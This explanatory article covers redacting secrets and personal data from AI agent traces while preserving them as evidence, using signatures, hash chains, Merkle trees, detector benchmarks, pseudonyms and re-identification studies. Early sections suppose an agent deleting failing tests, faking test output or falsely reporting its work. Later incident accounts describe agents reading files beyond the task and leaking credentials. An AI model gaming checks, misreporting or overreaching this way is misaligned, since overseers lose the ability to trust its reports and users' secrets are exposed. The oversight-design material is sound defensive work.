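# Redacting secrets and personal data from AI agent traces while keeping them usable as evidence

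## Agent traces as evidence, and the secrets they hold

An AI agent is a language model with tools for running commands, reading files, querying databases and calling web services. A surrounding program lets it use these tools to work on a task until it stops. A trace is the ordered record of one run. It contains the agent's instructions, messages and tool calls, and the tool outputs, which are what those calls returned. Developers read traces to find faults. Auditors, customers and incident investigators read them to check whether the agent did the work it reported.

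The same traces accumulate passwords, customer data and proprietary code, because agents handle such material in ordinary work and the capture software copies whatever passes through it. Companies respond by redacting traces, restricting who may open them, or deleting them. Redaction means removing or replacing part of a record so that a given reader cannot learn what that part contained. This can make a trace less reliable as evidence, because someone who sees only the edited copy may be unable to tell whether an edit hid a password or a failed test.

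The recorder is the component that captures and signs the trace, and it should ideally be outside the agent's control. The holder, typically the company that ran the agent, keeps the signed trace and decides what to show. The verifier, such as a customer or an outside auditor, checks a trace it did not make. A holder may withhold part of a trace for good or bad reasons, and the verifier usually cannot tell which.

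### A trace of five records

In a short example run, an agent has to fix a bug in a billing program, and its trace has five records. The trace stores each tool output with the call that produced it, a sequence number and the time.

| Record | Kind | Content | Sensitive matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Instruction | The task: repair the fault, run the tests, leave customer records unchanged | None |
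| R1 | Tool output | A configuration file with a database's address, user name and password | The password |
| R2 | Tool output | Test output reading "214 passed, 0 failed" | None |
| R3 | Tool output | A query result with a customer's email address and phone number | Both contact details |
| R4 | Message | The agent's report that the tests pass and that it changed no customer record | None |

R2 and R4 are both evidence about whether the tests pass, but R2 is much stronger. The test program printed R2, and the recorder captured it on its way to the model, so R2 can be false only if something went wrong in the test program, the machine or the recorder. A language model generated R4 as text, and it could have written the same sentence after a failed run or without running the tests at all.

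This advantage has limits because the agent normally chooses which command to run. It could delete the failing tests first, or run a script that only prints "214 passed, 0 failed". A verifier should therefore see the command as well as its output, and ideally the state of the test files when the command ran. The advantage disappears if the agent can write to the log, so the recorder should run in a separate program between the agent and its tools.

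The other claim in R4, that the agent changed no customer record, is harder to support. The query in R3 only read data, but the claim covers the whole run, so no single tool output can establish it. The verifier needs every database command the agent issued and some assurance that none is missing, because a missing record between R3 and R4 could have contained a command that overwrote the phone number. Even a full list of tool calls may not be enough, since the test program run in R2 could have written to the database itself. The recorder would also have to monitor the database connection.

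### Hashes, signatures and anchors

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and computes a fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit digests, which programmers usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing even one byte gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, or to recover an input from its digest except by trying candidates.

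A digest doesn't show who computed it, so anyone who alters R2 can compute a new digest for the altered text and hand over both. A digital signature lets others detect this substitution. The recorder generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The recorder then signs a message with the private key. Verification uses the public key to check the signature against the message, and either accepts or rejects it. Without the private key, no one can feasibly produce a signature that passes. Most schemes hash the message and sign the digest, so the signature on a long trace is as short as the signature on a sentence.

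Suppose the test run had ended with 9 failures, and the holder changes the 9 to 0 before handing the trace over. The verifier hashes the text it received and gets a digest that differs from the one the recorder signed, so verification fails, as it should. But verification also fails if the holder replaces the password in R1 with asterisks, because that changes bytes too. The failure doesn't indicate where the text was changed or why. An ordinary signature over the whole text therefore cannot distinguish an honest redaction from a forgery, and most of the technical work on redacting signed records starts from this limitation.

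Signing each record separately leaves another hole, because the holder can drop R3 along with its signature and the other four records still verify. A hash chain prevents this by placing in each record the digest of the one before. Writing H for the hash function, the recorder computes:

- d0 = H(R0)
- d1 = H(d0, R1)
- d2 = H(d1, R2)
- d3 = H(d2, R3)
- d4 = H(d3, R4)

The recorder signs the last value, d4, which is the chain head. Changing a byte in R1 changes d1 and every digest after it, so the recomputed head no longer matches the signed one. Removing R3 also causes a mismatch. But if the recorder signs a new head after every record, a holder could cut off the records after R2 and present R0 to R2 as the whole run, because they still form a valid chain. The verifier can detect this if the recorder signs a closing entry that states the number of records, or if the verifier has an independent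 way to learn the final head.

Checking one record against a chain means working forward through every record after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. For five records, R0 to R4, the recorder hashes each one to get leaf digests L0 to L4, then hashes digests together in pairs until only the root remains. It computes A = H(L0, L1), B = H(L2, L3), C = H(A, B), and the root, H(C, L4). The root commits the recorder to every leaf. To prove that R2 belongs to the trace, the holder supplies R2 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the digests L3, A and L4. The verifier hashes R2 to get L2, combines it with L3 to get B, combines A with B to get C, combines C with L4, and compares the result with the signed root. For a trace of a million records, the proof needs only about 20 digests.

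The verifier has checked R2 without seeing the password in R1 or the contact details in R3. But a reader who holds the digest of something guessable, such as a phone number in a known format, can hash every candidate until one matches, unless the recorder mixed in a random value (a salt) before hashing.

All of this assumes that the holder cannot use the recorder's private key. If one company runs the recorder and keeps the traces, it can alter R2, recompute the digests and sign again, and the result will still verify. The safeguard is an anchor, a copy of the chain head or Merkle root kept where the holder cannot rewrite it, such as the customer's own server, a timestamping service or a public append-only log. If the root anchored in March differs from the root recomputed in June, someone has changed the trace in between. An anchor does not protect records made since the previous anchor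 until it exists, so if the recorder anchors once a week, a dishonest holder has up to a week to alter new records undetected.

### Four properties that redaction can damage

A verifier wants to know which recorder produced a trace, that its content is unaltered, and that no record from the run is missing. We can call these three properties (origin, unaltered content and completeness) evidential integrity. The verifier also needs enough readable content to judge the claim at issue. A trace can have strong evidential integrity but little readable content, or the reverse.

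Different ways of redacting the five-record trace damage different properties. If the holder overwrites the password in R1 after signing, the signature fails. The verifier can then no longer prove that the content is unaltered or where it came from, because only the signature tied the text to the recorder. If the holder then signs the redacted copy with its own key, verification succeeds again, but it proves only that the holder vouches for this version. That may be useful, though much less so when the holder is under suspicion.

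Leaving out R3 and rebuilding the chain around the gap makes the trace incomplete. R2 still supports the test result, but the trace no longer supports the statement that the agent changed no customer record, because the verifier can't rule out a missing database command. At the other extreme, a holder could hand over only the leaf digests and the signed root. If the recorder had also signed the number of records, the verifier could confirm origin, unaltered content and completeness, but would see only five hexadecimal digests and couldn't tell whether any test had passed.

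How much of a trace must stay readable depends on the claim being checked. Neither half of R4 depends on the database password, but the address in the same file could matter a good deal, since it may be the only indication of whether the agent was working on a test database or the live one. A tool that blanks out all of R1 hides the address along with the password, so a reader may be unable to tell which database it was. Blanking out only the password avoids this problem. The precision of detection (finding secrets and personal data in the text) therefore affects the value of the evidence as well as its safety.

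### How secrets enter traces

Records like R1 are common because coding agents read configuration files whole. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that failed to find its configuration file during a routine code review, read out all the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, and the leaked material included production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system, none of which the code review needed.

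A close real-world match for R1 came to light in July 2026. A researcher known as Cerblab planted fake secrets in a project and examined the network traffic of Grok Build, SpaceXAI's command-line coding agent. According to the findings quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, the tool sent the verbatim contents of a secrets file off the machine twice. One copy was in the live request to the model, which is hard to avoid once an agent has opened a file. The other was in a session archive bound for a storage bucket for traces. The tool also uploaded the whole repository with its history, including files the agent had never opened.

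Users could turn off a switch labelled "Improve the model", but this did not stop the upload. The Hacker News (2026) explained that the switch controlled whether the company could train on the data, while a separate server setting that enabled trace uploads stayed on. SpaceXAI then announced that it would delete the uploaded customer data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that developers whose repositories contained keys or passwords might have to replace them. Deletion was surely the right response to an upload that customers had not knowingly agreed to, but it also destroys the evidence that could have shown whose keys were uploaded, unless the company first made a list.

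### The Cursor and Fireworks incident

In autumn 2026 an attacker used secrets in stored traces to greatly expand a break-in involving Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other firms. The fullest account is Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November.

Cursor shared data with Fireworks through a read-only storage bucket and gave Fireworks an access key. Fireworks exposed the key, according to Cursor, and an attacker used it to copy data from the bucket. Read-only access prevented the attacker from changing the data but not from copying it. The bucket held coding agent traces, mostly from 2025, from sessions in which users had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Cursor's terms allowed it to train models on these traces.

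A few of the traces contained unredacted credentials. Starting with those, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor uses internally and reached archived source code, customer support data and emails, usage metrics, summaries of some coding agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team. Cursor does not explain how credentials in stored traces gave access to its internal tools. Perhaps some of the traces came from its own staff's sessions.

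The attacker found another credential in the internal data and used it to move from reading data to tampering with software. On 29 October, the attacker placed malicious copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding extension, on the cache that served Cursor's extension marketplace. Open VSX, the marketplace's upstream source, never held the tampered version. Cursor wrote in a notice that day that the copies were available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, roughly eleven hours (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The tampered extension tried to install a backdoor for remote login. Cursor last saw activity by the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

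According to Cursor, fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, which are the keys programs use to access online services. Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed, and at most 5,000 users potentially received the tampered extension. These percentages are a poor guide to the risk, because the attacker needed only a few working credentials, and people could have downloaded the extension without having any data in the bucket.

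Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports two incidents. In early October, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to enter customer accounts. The second incident occurred on 24 October at an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' machines. The investigation of the early October breach found that it had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. In its own account, Cursor does not link the exposed key to either date.

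Signatures, chains and anchors would not have helped here, because a thief can use a live password from a signed trace as easily as one from an unsigned trace. Redacting the traces before they went into the shared bucket would have broken the sequence. Little evidence would have been lost, since the bucket served model training and the originals could have stayed elsewhere under tighter control. Deleting traces after a set period might also have helped, since most of them dated from the previous year. But Cursor was able to email administrators lists of the specific keys they had to replace only because the traces, or some record of the keys in them, still existed.

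### Stored prompts and live keys

On 21 November, Together AI, another company that runs models for customers, disclosed a related leak of some of the prompts that customers had submitted to one of its services in June and July (*Security event*, 2026). *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the company's explanation that staff had stored samples of prompts in a private repository for software testing, and an AI coding agent then committed a credential for that repository to public code. An intruder downloaded the samples, searched them for credentials to other services and tested whether these worked. Five of the tested credentials were decoys from the security company Dragos. When Together AI disclosed the leak, it had not yet established whether the samples also held real credentials.

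Dragos planted the decoys as part of a larger experiment. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that between July and November Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique links and credentials, and watched for anyone using them. Attackers had been copying data inside three providers for months. In the largest breach, they took a couple of hundred decoy keys for Amazon's cloud and tested some within hours. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. Later scrubbing by the provider would not have protected those keys, so the customer would have had to remove them before sending the request.

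Logs can expose secrets even at companies that sell confidentiality. NEAR AI offers processing inside protected hardware. In November, an intruder exploited a flaw in the software that runs its models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the intruder retrieved chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older deployment outside that hardware, and that logs had exposed two customers' API keys. The company revoked the keys.

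The database owner can revoke the password in R1 by changing it. The old password in the trace then no longer works, and the record is about as safe to show as any other configuration file. The customer in R3 cannot revoke a phone number this way, so the copy in the trace stays sensitive for as long as the number is in use.

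## Finding and replacing secrets and personal data

To redact the five-record trace, a company has to find the password in R1 and the email address and phone number in R3. A person could do this by eye for one trace, but a company with thousands of runs a day needs software, which will miss some secrets and flag some harmless text. Recall is the share of real secrets that a detector finds, and a detector with poor recall leaves passwords in the trace. Precision is the share of its findings that are real secrets. When precision is poor, redaction removes text that a verifier may need, such as a test count or the identifier of a code version. Many benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

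Most products combine several detectors. *redact* (2026), a software package for scrubbing agent transcripts, masks a string if any of its methods flags it. This raises recall, but it also accumulates false positives from every method.

### Known formats and random strings

The simplest detector searches for known key formats. Access keys for Amazon's cloud often begin with AKIA, and GitHub's personal access tokens with ghp_, so a short pattern finds them equally well in a command, a log or a settings file. Grafana's monitoring product documentation, *PII and secrets redaction*, lists such patterns for cloud, payment and AI providers, along with private keys and database connection strings. If R1 stored the database login as a single connection string, one of these patterns would find the password. These patterns miss passwords that appear on their own, because they have no fixed format,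 and keys from providers for which no one has written a rule.

Entropy tests look for randomness instead. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. A string of identical characters scores 0, and one in which 16 characters occur equally often scores 4. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, flags strings from about 3.5 bits per character, while *redact* uses 4.5. A hexadecimal string has only 16 possible characters, so it cannot score above 4, and a threshold of 4.5 misses every purely hexadecimal key. That threshold also preserves the trace's SHA-256 digests, which are hexadecimal too and which a verifier needs. A threshold of 3.5 would catch many of the keys but remove most of the digests too.

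Short keys can also fall below the entropy threshold. *Rare Not Random*, an essay by a scanner developer, gives the example e2aa9ae57d893a1, which has an entropy of only about 3.1. The essay proposes running the string through a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into chunks for a language model, and measuring how long the chunks are, because random strings break into shorter chunks than ordinary words do. When the developer combined each test with a filter for ordinary words, the tokenizer test had a recall of 95.8% on CredData, a public collection of code files with labelled credentials, against 67.1% for entropy.

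### Checking whether a credential works

A string that looks like a key may be an expired key or an example from a manual, so some scanners test it with the provider. One of them, plenoai's *pleno-dlp* (2026), has 600 built-in detectors and can make this call for the types of secret where it is safe. A successful call is close to proof that the key works, so the security team can replace those keys first.

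A live check also sends the secret over the network and may leave an entry in the provider's access log, which a later investigator could mistake for the attacker's activity. A failed check would be a poor reason to leave R1's password in the trace, since the database may accept connections only from inside the company. *redact* checks structure without making network calls, such as whether a GitHub token's built-in checksum matches or whether a card number passes the standard digit test. These checks can show that a string is well formed, but not that a key still works.

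### Field names, trained models and language models

R1 probably contains something like DB_PASSWORD= followed by the value, so a rule can identify the password by its field name, whatever the value looks like. Grafana's scanner applies such rules to tool arguments and outputs but not to the model's own prose, where they would cause more false alarms. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes a similar rule for sentences such as "the admin password is ...". The rule applies only if the value also looks random, because LangWatch treats over-redaction as a bug as serious as a leak. The rule might therefore miss a weak password made from ordinary words.

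Personal data is harder to find with rules. Grafana's scanner removes email addresses by default but does not look for phone numbers or names, so it would redact half of what is sensitive in R3. Named-entity models cover more kinds of personal data because they learn from labelled text to mark items such as names and addresses. Microsoft's Presidio combines such a model with patterns. GLiNER is a family of small models that take the categories to look for as input.

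OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a newer example that a company can run on a laptop. It reads the text once and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability for each of eight categories, including "secret" (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). A second step picks the most likely sequence of labels that forms complete spans, so that the model doesn't mark only the middle of a phone number.

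The filter relies heavily on nearby words. When a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before a phone number, the filter found 91.9% of the numbers, but it found only 31.8% when the number stood alone. For secrets, the figures were 70.8% and 36.1%. Tool outputs often provide few such words. A query like the one in R3 may print the heading "phone" once and then hundreds of bare numbers.

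General language models can use wider context and detect information outside fixed categories. Grafana offers one as a judge for cases such as an address written out in a sentence. The judge adds a model call to each request, and the raw text goes to another outside party unless the judge runs on the company's own machines.

### Encoded values, split values and screenshots

Base64, a common way of writing bytes as plain text, turns a key that begins with AKIA into a string that begins with QUtJQ, so a rule that looks for AKIA no longer matches. A scanner can decode such strings and search again. Help Net Security reports that the open-source scanner Betterleaks handles doubly and triply encoded secrets by default.

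A scanner can't recover an encrypted secret unless it can also find the key. In *SecretSifter*, Gorijala (2026) tested nine scanners on 198 values from one organisation's live web applications. Of these values, 37 were encrypted settings whose decryption key was in the same code, where an attacker could find it. Gorijala's own tool, also called SecretSifter, has a dedicated decryptor and recovered all 37, while the other eight scanners recovered none.

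Error messages and process listings can contain secrets in forms that simple rules miss. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a command that listed running programs and printed an Azure key from one program's start-up line. The key was the fallback value inside a shell expression, so a rule that searches for a name, an equals sign and a key could miss it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied add-on instructions and code for agents, and attributed 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found to debug logging. Agent frameworks pass all of a program's printed output to the model, and from there it enters the trace.

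Line breaks also cause errors in trained models. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter had 45.3% precision and 81.2% recall on values broken across lines, and it labeled pieces of a web address as people's names. Recall was 63.1% on values with unusual spacing inside them.

A text scanner finds nothing in a screenshot unless another program first extracts the words. Zhao (2026), in *WebPII*, instead trained a detector on images of shopping sites. On a measure that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true area enough, the detector scored 0.753 for locating personal data, against 0.357 for text extraction. Scanned documents are even harder. Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026), in *LeakageBench*, gave GPT-5.5 a code tool to help it locate identifiers in 500 document images, and critical leakage at page level was still 96.8%. For now it seems safer to withhold screenshots from outside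 readers. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding-agent sessions, leaves out the images users attached to their prompts.

### Proprietary code

These detectors cannot identify confidential source code by its text, because its confidentiality depends on where it came from. The same line granting a 7% discount after three years could be a trade secret or part of a textbook exercise. The recorder therefore needs to store the source file path and repository with each tool output. A policy can then withhold files from the company's private repositories and leave open-source packages readable.

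This works well when the agent opens one file, because the path is in the tool call. It works less well when a search command returns lines from fifty files, when an error message includes the failing code, or when the agent repeats a function in its report. The company could extend the "private" label to everything the agent wrote after opening a private file, but the label would soon cover most of the trace. Comparing the trace with an index of the company's own code would catch copied passages but not paraphrases. Paths also need checking, because a file name can reveal a customer or a planned layoff.

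People who prepare traces for research or training often use blunter methods. *TrajLong* (2026) describes a training set built from real agent sessions. Its developers used a language model to flag confidential company projects and discarded every flagged session. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the load that coding agents put on servers, released traces with character counts, timestamps and pseudonyms but no message or tool text. If R2 were treated this way, it would show that a command ran and how many characters it returned, but not whether the tests passed.

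### Measured error rates

These results for secrets come from Gorijala's test of web code and from tests on CredData. The CredData rows are not strictly comparable with each other because OpenAI counted tokens and *Rare Not Random* used its own scoring.

| Detector | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 198 values in web code | 86.8% | 79.8% |
| TruffleHog | 198 values in web code | 89.9% | 35.9% |
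| SecretFinder | 198 values in web code | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| Privacy Filter | CredData | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Tokenizer test with word filter | CredData | 80.4% | 95.8% |
| Entropy test with word filter | CredData | 76.6% | 67.1% |

SecretSifter's lead should be discounted somewhat, because Gorijala wrote the tool knowing what credentials this organisation used, and 40 of the 198 values are identifiers that are not secret on their own. When Gorijala gave several rival scanners six extra rules for the local formats, the strongest rival became statistically indistinguishable from SecretSifter on unencrypted text. A company that redacts traces may therefore gain more from adding a few rules for its own key formats than from changing scanners.

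Scanner rankings also change with the test material. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) compares a project's own scanner with Gitleaks and TruffleHog. The project's scanner had the worst precision on constructed examples. On 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, it reported the fewest findings per thousand lines, 0.034 against 0.208 for Gitleaks, although some of the difference came from exceptions its developers tuned for their own code.

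Detectors of personal data vary even more. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. When any overlap with the right span counted as a hit, the F1 scores were 0.636 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.597 for GPT-4.1, 0.512 for Privacy Filter, 0.320 for GLiNER and 0.195 for Presidio. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, such as health information, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found 2% of partial mentions such as "J. Smith", compared with 84% for Claude. Newer language models would probably do better.

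Privacy Filter's 0.512 is far below the 0.974 that OpenAI reports on a corrected version of another synthetic dataset. Part of the gap comes from differences in languages and categories, and part from disagreement about what to remove. On legal and medical questions where only the writer's own details were labelled, the filter scored 0.545 as shipped and 0.962 after training on a tenth of the examples. A published score is therefore a weak guide to performance on a company's traces. Planting fake secrets in those traces and counting how many remain after redaction would be a better test.

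People may not agree on whether some information should be redacted. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. Participants agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the items marked as mandatory to redact, but on only 47.7% of those marked as dependent on context. In an agent trace, API keys would be mandatory to redact, while the name of a customer's project might depend on context.

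### What 99% recall leaves behind

Suppose a company has 100,000 traces with two secrets in each, and its detector has 99% recall, higher than any in the table.

- Secrets in total: 100,000 × 2 = 200,000
- Secrets missed: 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000
- Traces with at least one missed secret, if misses are independent: 100,000 × (1 − 0.99²) = 1,990

At Privacy Filter's recall of 96.5%, the company would miss 7,000 secrets, and at TruffleHog's 35.9% it would miss 128,200. To expect fewer than one missed secret, it would need a recall above 99.9995%. The attacker in the Cursor incident needed only a few working credentials.

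A second detector with 99% recall would cut the 2,000 misses to 20 if the two detectors failed independently. They usually don't, because an encrypted value or an unfamiliar key format tends to defeat both. The same key can also appear in hundreds of traces, so the 2,000 misses might be copies of a few dozen keys. That would make the keys easier to replace but give a thief many chances to find each one.

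At this scale, imperfect precision also leads to many wrong redactions. If the detector finds 198,000 real secrets at 90% precision, it flags 220,000 items in all, and 22,000 of them are harmless text that gets removed.

### What to put in the gap

After finding a value, the software has to replace it with something. Suppose the email address in R3 is ana@client.example.

| Replacement | R3 would show | What a later reader can still learn |
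|---|---|---|
| Blank marker | [REDACTED] | That something was here |
| Typed marker | [EMAIL] | That it was an email address |
| Consistent pseudonym | [EMAIL_1] | Also, whether the same address appears elsewhere |
| Format-preserving fake | kim@shop.example | How the value fitted into the text or command, and, if the fake is consistent, where it recurs |

A blank marker reveals the least and is often enough for a password. A typed marker lets a reader count leaked keys or see that a query returned contact details rather than prices. Typed markers seem to affect some kinds of analysis very little. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for working out which of several agents wrote each part of a text, and its accuracy barely changed when typed markers replaced personal data.

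To check the claim in R4 that the agent changed no customer record, a verifier may need to know whether the customer in R3 is also the target of a later command. The redacted trace shows this only if the software replaces a value with the same pseudonym each time it appears. A reader can guess a phone number from its plain hash, so the software should derive the pseudonym from a keyed hash, which uses a secret key as well as the value. The company also has to decide which traces should share pseudonyms. If [EMAIL_1] means the same person in every trace, both an auditor and anyone trying to identify that customer can follow them across a year of runs.

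Fake values keep commands and settings files working, but they can mislead readers. A reader who doesn't know about the replacement may take kim@shop.example for the customer's real address, and a fake phone number may belong to a real person. A trace with fake values therefore needs a separate list of every replacement. The next section discusses whether the recorder signs the trace before or after these replacements.

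### SlotGuard

Xia and Park's SlotGuard combines pseudonyms and fake values. It runs between the agent and the model provider and rewrites tool outputs before they leave the user's machine. When the model answers with a command, SlotGuard puts the real values back just before the command runs.

SlotGuard first uses rules to look for paths, email addresses, host names and credentials. An optional small language model can then suggest names and file names that the rules missed, and SlotGuard accepts a suggestion only if the exact text appears in the input. In a test on 30 file names, the rules alone found 40% of the sensitive ones, and the rules and model together found all of them. The model takes about 0.7 seconds per call, while rewriting a whole turn with the rules takes about 14 microseconds.

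SlotGuard hides the identifying parts of a path and keeps the rest. For example, /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf becomes [REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf, which still shows that the agent opened a PDF in the legal folder. SlotGuard generates the underlying identifiers with a keyed hash, using a new key for each session. It replaces each credential with a random string in the same format. A local table links each replacement to its original, and a graph of related values helps SlotGuard detect a secret when part of it appears later.

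Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions and split 200 of the credentials into pieces. Without the graph, typed placeholders and format-preserving fakes each leaked 23.5% of the credentials, including every split one. The full system, which uses the graph, leaked none. In a separate test with 9,229 paths, it removed all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive.

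Xia and Park then tested whether four models could still do 200 tasks with the rewritten text. With generic redaction, each model succeeded on 2.5% of the tasks. Placeholders that included a type and a stable code raised this to 20.5–38.5%, and SlotGuard raised it to 89.5–100%, close to the scores with the original text. The tests didn't measure whether an auditor could judge the work, but an auditor, like the models, needs to see that a path led to a test file or that two commands used the same database.

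These tests used only planted secrets, and nobody tried to reconstruct the hidden values from the remaining text. SlotGuard failed to reject one of 24 hostile or malformed inputs. Its table of original values contains secrets, so a company that keeps the table for later audits has to guard it as closely as the raw trace.

### Identifying people from what remains

A person can still be identified after their name is removed if the remaining details fit only them. A job title, a town and an unusual project may each be harmless alone, but together they can identify someone. Searching for that person used to take an investigator hours, but language models with web search have made it easy.

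In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. Despite the redactions, a model with web search matched six of those 24 interviews to specific publications. In some cases the publication was a thesis, so its single author had to be the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

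In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. They also removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the agent's search identified 226 of them with 90% precision. The rate would probably be lower for people who try to hide their identity, since these users had linked to their own names.

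In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) verified matches for 43 of all 1,250 interviews (3.4%). Because no one outside Anthropic has the true names, they also built 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of these. Three models named 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training. For the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only the answers they marked as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%, so an attacker can tell fairly well which guesses to trust.

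Wen and Li applied standard redaction, masking named entities, to a sample of interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still succeeded on 85.3%. Replacing details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

Rewriting the text prevents re-identification better than redaction alone. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, used 53 of Anthropic's transcripts that an earlier attack had linked to an individual or a small group. After redaction with Presidio, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of them. The paper's own system, which uses a web-search model to find revealing details, then masks them and writes vaguer replacements, reduced that to between zero and seven. It kept 72% to 76% of the information that a researcher might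 want. The lost quarter could matter a good deal if the traces are used as evidence, and a rewritten tool output is no longer a verbatim record of what the tool returned.

These studies used interviews and forum posts, in which people talk about themselves. An agent's trace usually contains less personal information, but it may include a project name, an unusual error message or a commit time that also appears in a public repository. I expect many coding traces to be identifiable from these details, at least when the code later becomes public.

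### Edits that reveal what they removed

A language model that redacts a secret may reveal it when describing the change. In an example from *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026), a user asked an assistant to remove a password from some code before sharing it. The assistant replaced the password but then repeated it in a comment explaining the change.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "revision trace" for a statement in a model's reply about an edit the user requested. They found 26,753 revision requests in three public collections of conversations, and 8.8% of the replies contained such a statement. In the largest collection, 36.8% of replies to requests to withdraw an item contained one. Most of these statements do not reveal the item, so the researchers built RevLeakBench, a set of 100 tasks, to measure how often a reader could recover it. Six models wrote messages, reports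 and code comments after a user had asked for an item and then withdrawn it. About half of the results mentioned the edit, and a reader with only the final text could recover the withdrawn item from about 13%.

Recovery was more common for personal information, at 18.7%. It was zero for credentials, but only six of the 200 items were credentials, and the password example shows that they can be recovered. Even when told that the recipient would see its whole reply, the model left revision traces in 36.4% of the results.

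Deleting the sentence about the edit reduced the number of items the reader recovered from 303 to 24, among 1,239 results with revision traces. A company that uses a language model as a redactor should therefore have it return only the positions of the text to remove, and let ordinary software delete it. The agent's own messages need the same scan as its tool outputs, because a report like R4 could quote a password while saying that the agent had removed it from a file.

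## Signing before or after redaction, and hashes of removed text

A company can remove the password from R1 before the recorder receives the text, between capture and signing, or after signing. The timing determines what the signature covers and whether anyone can later correct the detector's mistakes.

| Order | What the signature covers | If the detector missed a secret | If it removed too much |
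|---|---|---|---|
| Never capture | The text that passed the filter | The secret is in the signed trace | The text is lost |
| Redact, then sign | The redacted text | The secret is in the signed trace | The text is lost unless someone kept the raw record |
| Sign, then redact | The original text | The holder can redact again from the original | The holder can restore the text |

Never recording a secret protects it best, because there is then no raw record for a thief to copy. A filter between the tools and the recorder would delete the password before R1 reached the recorder. The signature would then show only that the recorder received the filtered text. The verifier would have to trust the filter, because nobody could check its work afterwards. If the filter wrongly deleted "214 passed, 0 failed" as personal data, the best evidence of the test result would be lost.

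In the simplest arrangement, the recorder redacts the raw trace and then signs the result. An ordinary signature is enough, and any verifier can check it. But the verifier has to trust whoever controls the recorder to remove only secrets, since a dishonest operator could remove a failed test result by labeling it a password. A missed secret is also hard to remove after signing, because deleting it breaks the signature and may be impossible if the signed text is already in an append-only log.

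Signing before redaction requires less trust, because the recorder only has to copy the text faithfully. The holder can then redact a different copy for each reader, and can make a cleaner one later with a better detector. But the holder must keep a store of raw records full of live secrets, like the one the attacker found in the Cursor incident. The redacted copy also fails an ordinary signature check, so either the recorder must prepare for redaction when it signs, as the next two sections describe, or an auditor whom both sides trust must compare the two versions and sign the copy.

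As a compromise, several designs for agent logs leave the sensitive value out of the signed record and include its digest instead.

### Field-tier minimization

Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes a service that approves or refuses an agent's actions. Before the agent sends an email, for example, software in the customer's own environment asks the service for permission, and the service writes its decision to an append-only log. Such a log would normally fill up with recipients and subject lines that nobody can delete. Oswal keeps most of these values inside the customer's environment by assigning each field of each action to a tier:

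- **Policy** fields leave the environment unchanged, because a rule may need them and they do not identify anyone. The size of an email is one.
- **Derived** fields leave only in a less revealing form, such as the domain of an email address.
- **Payload** fields never leave, because no rule needs them. A field that nobody has classified counts as payload.

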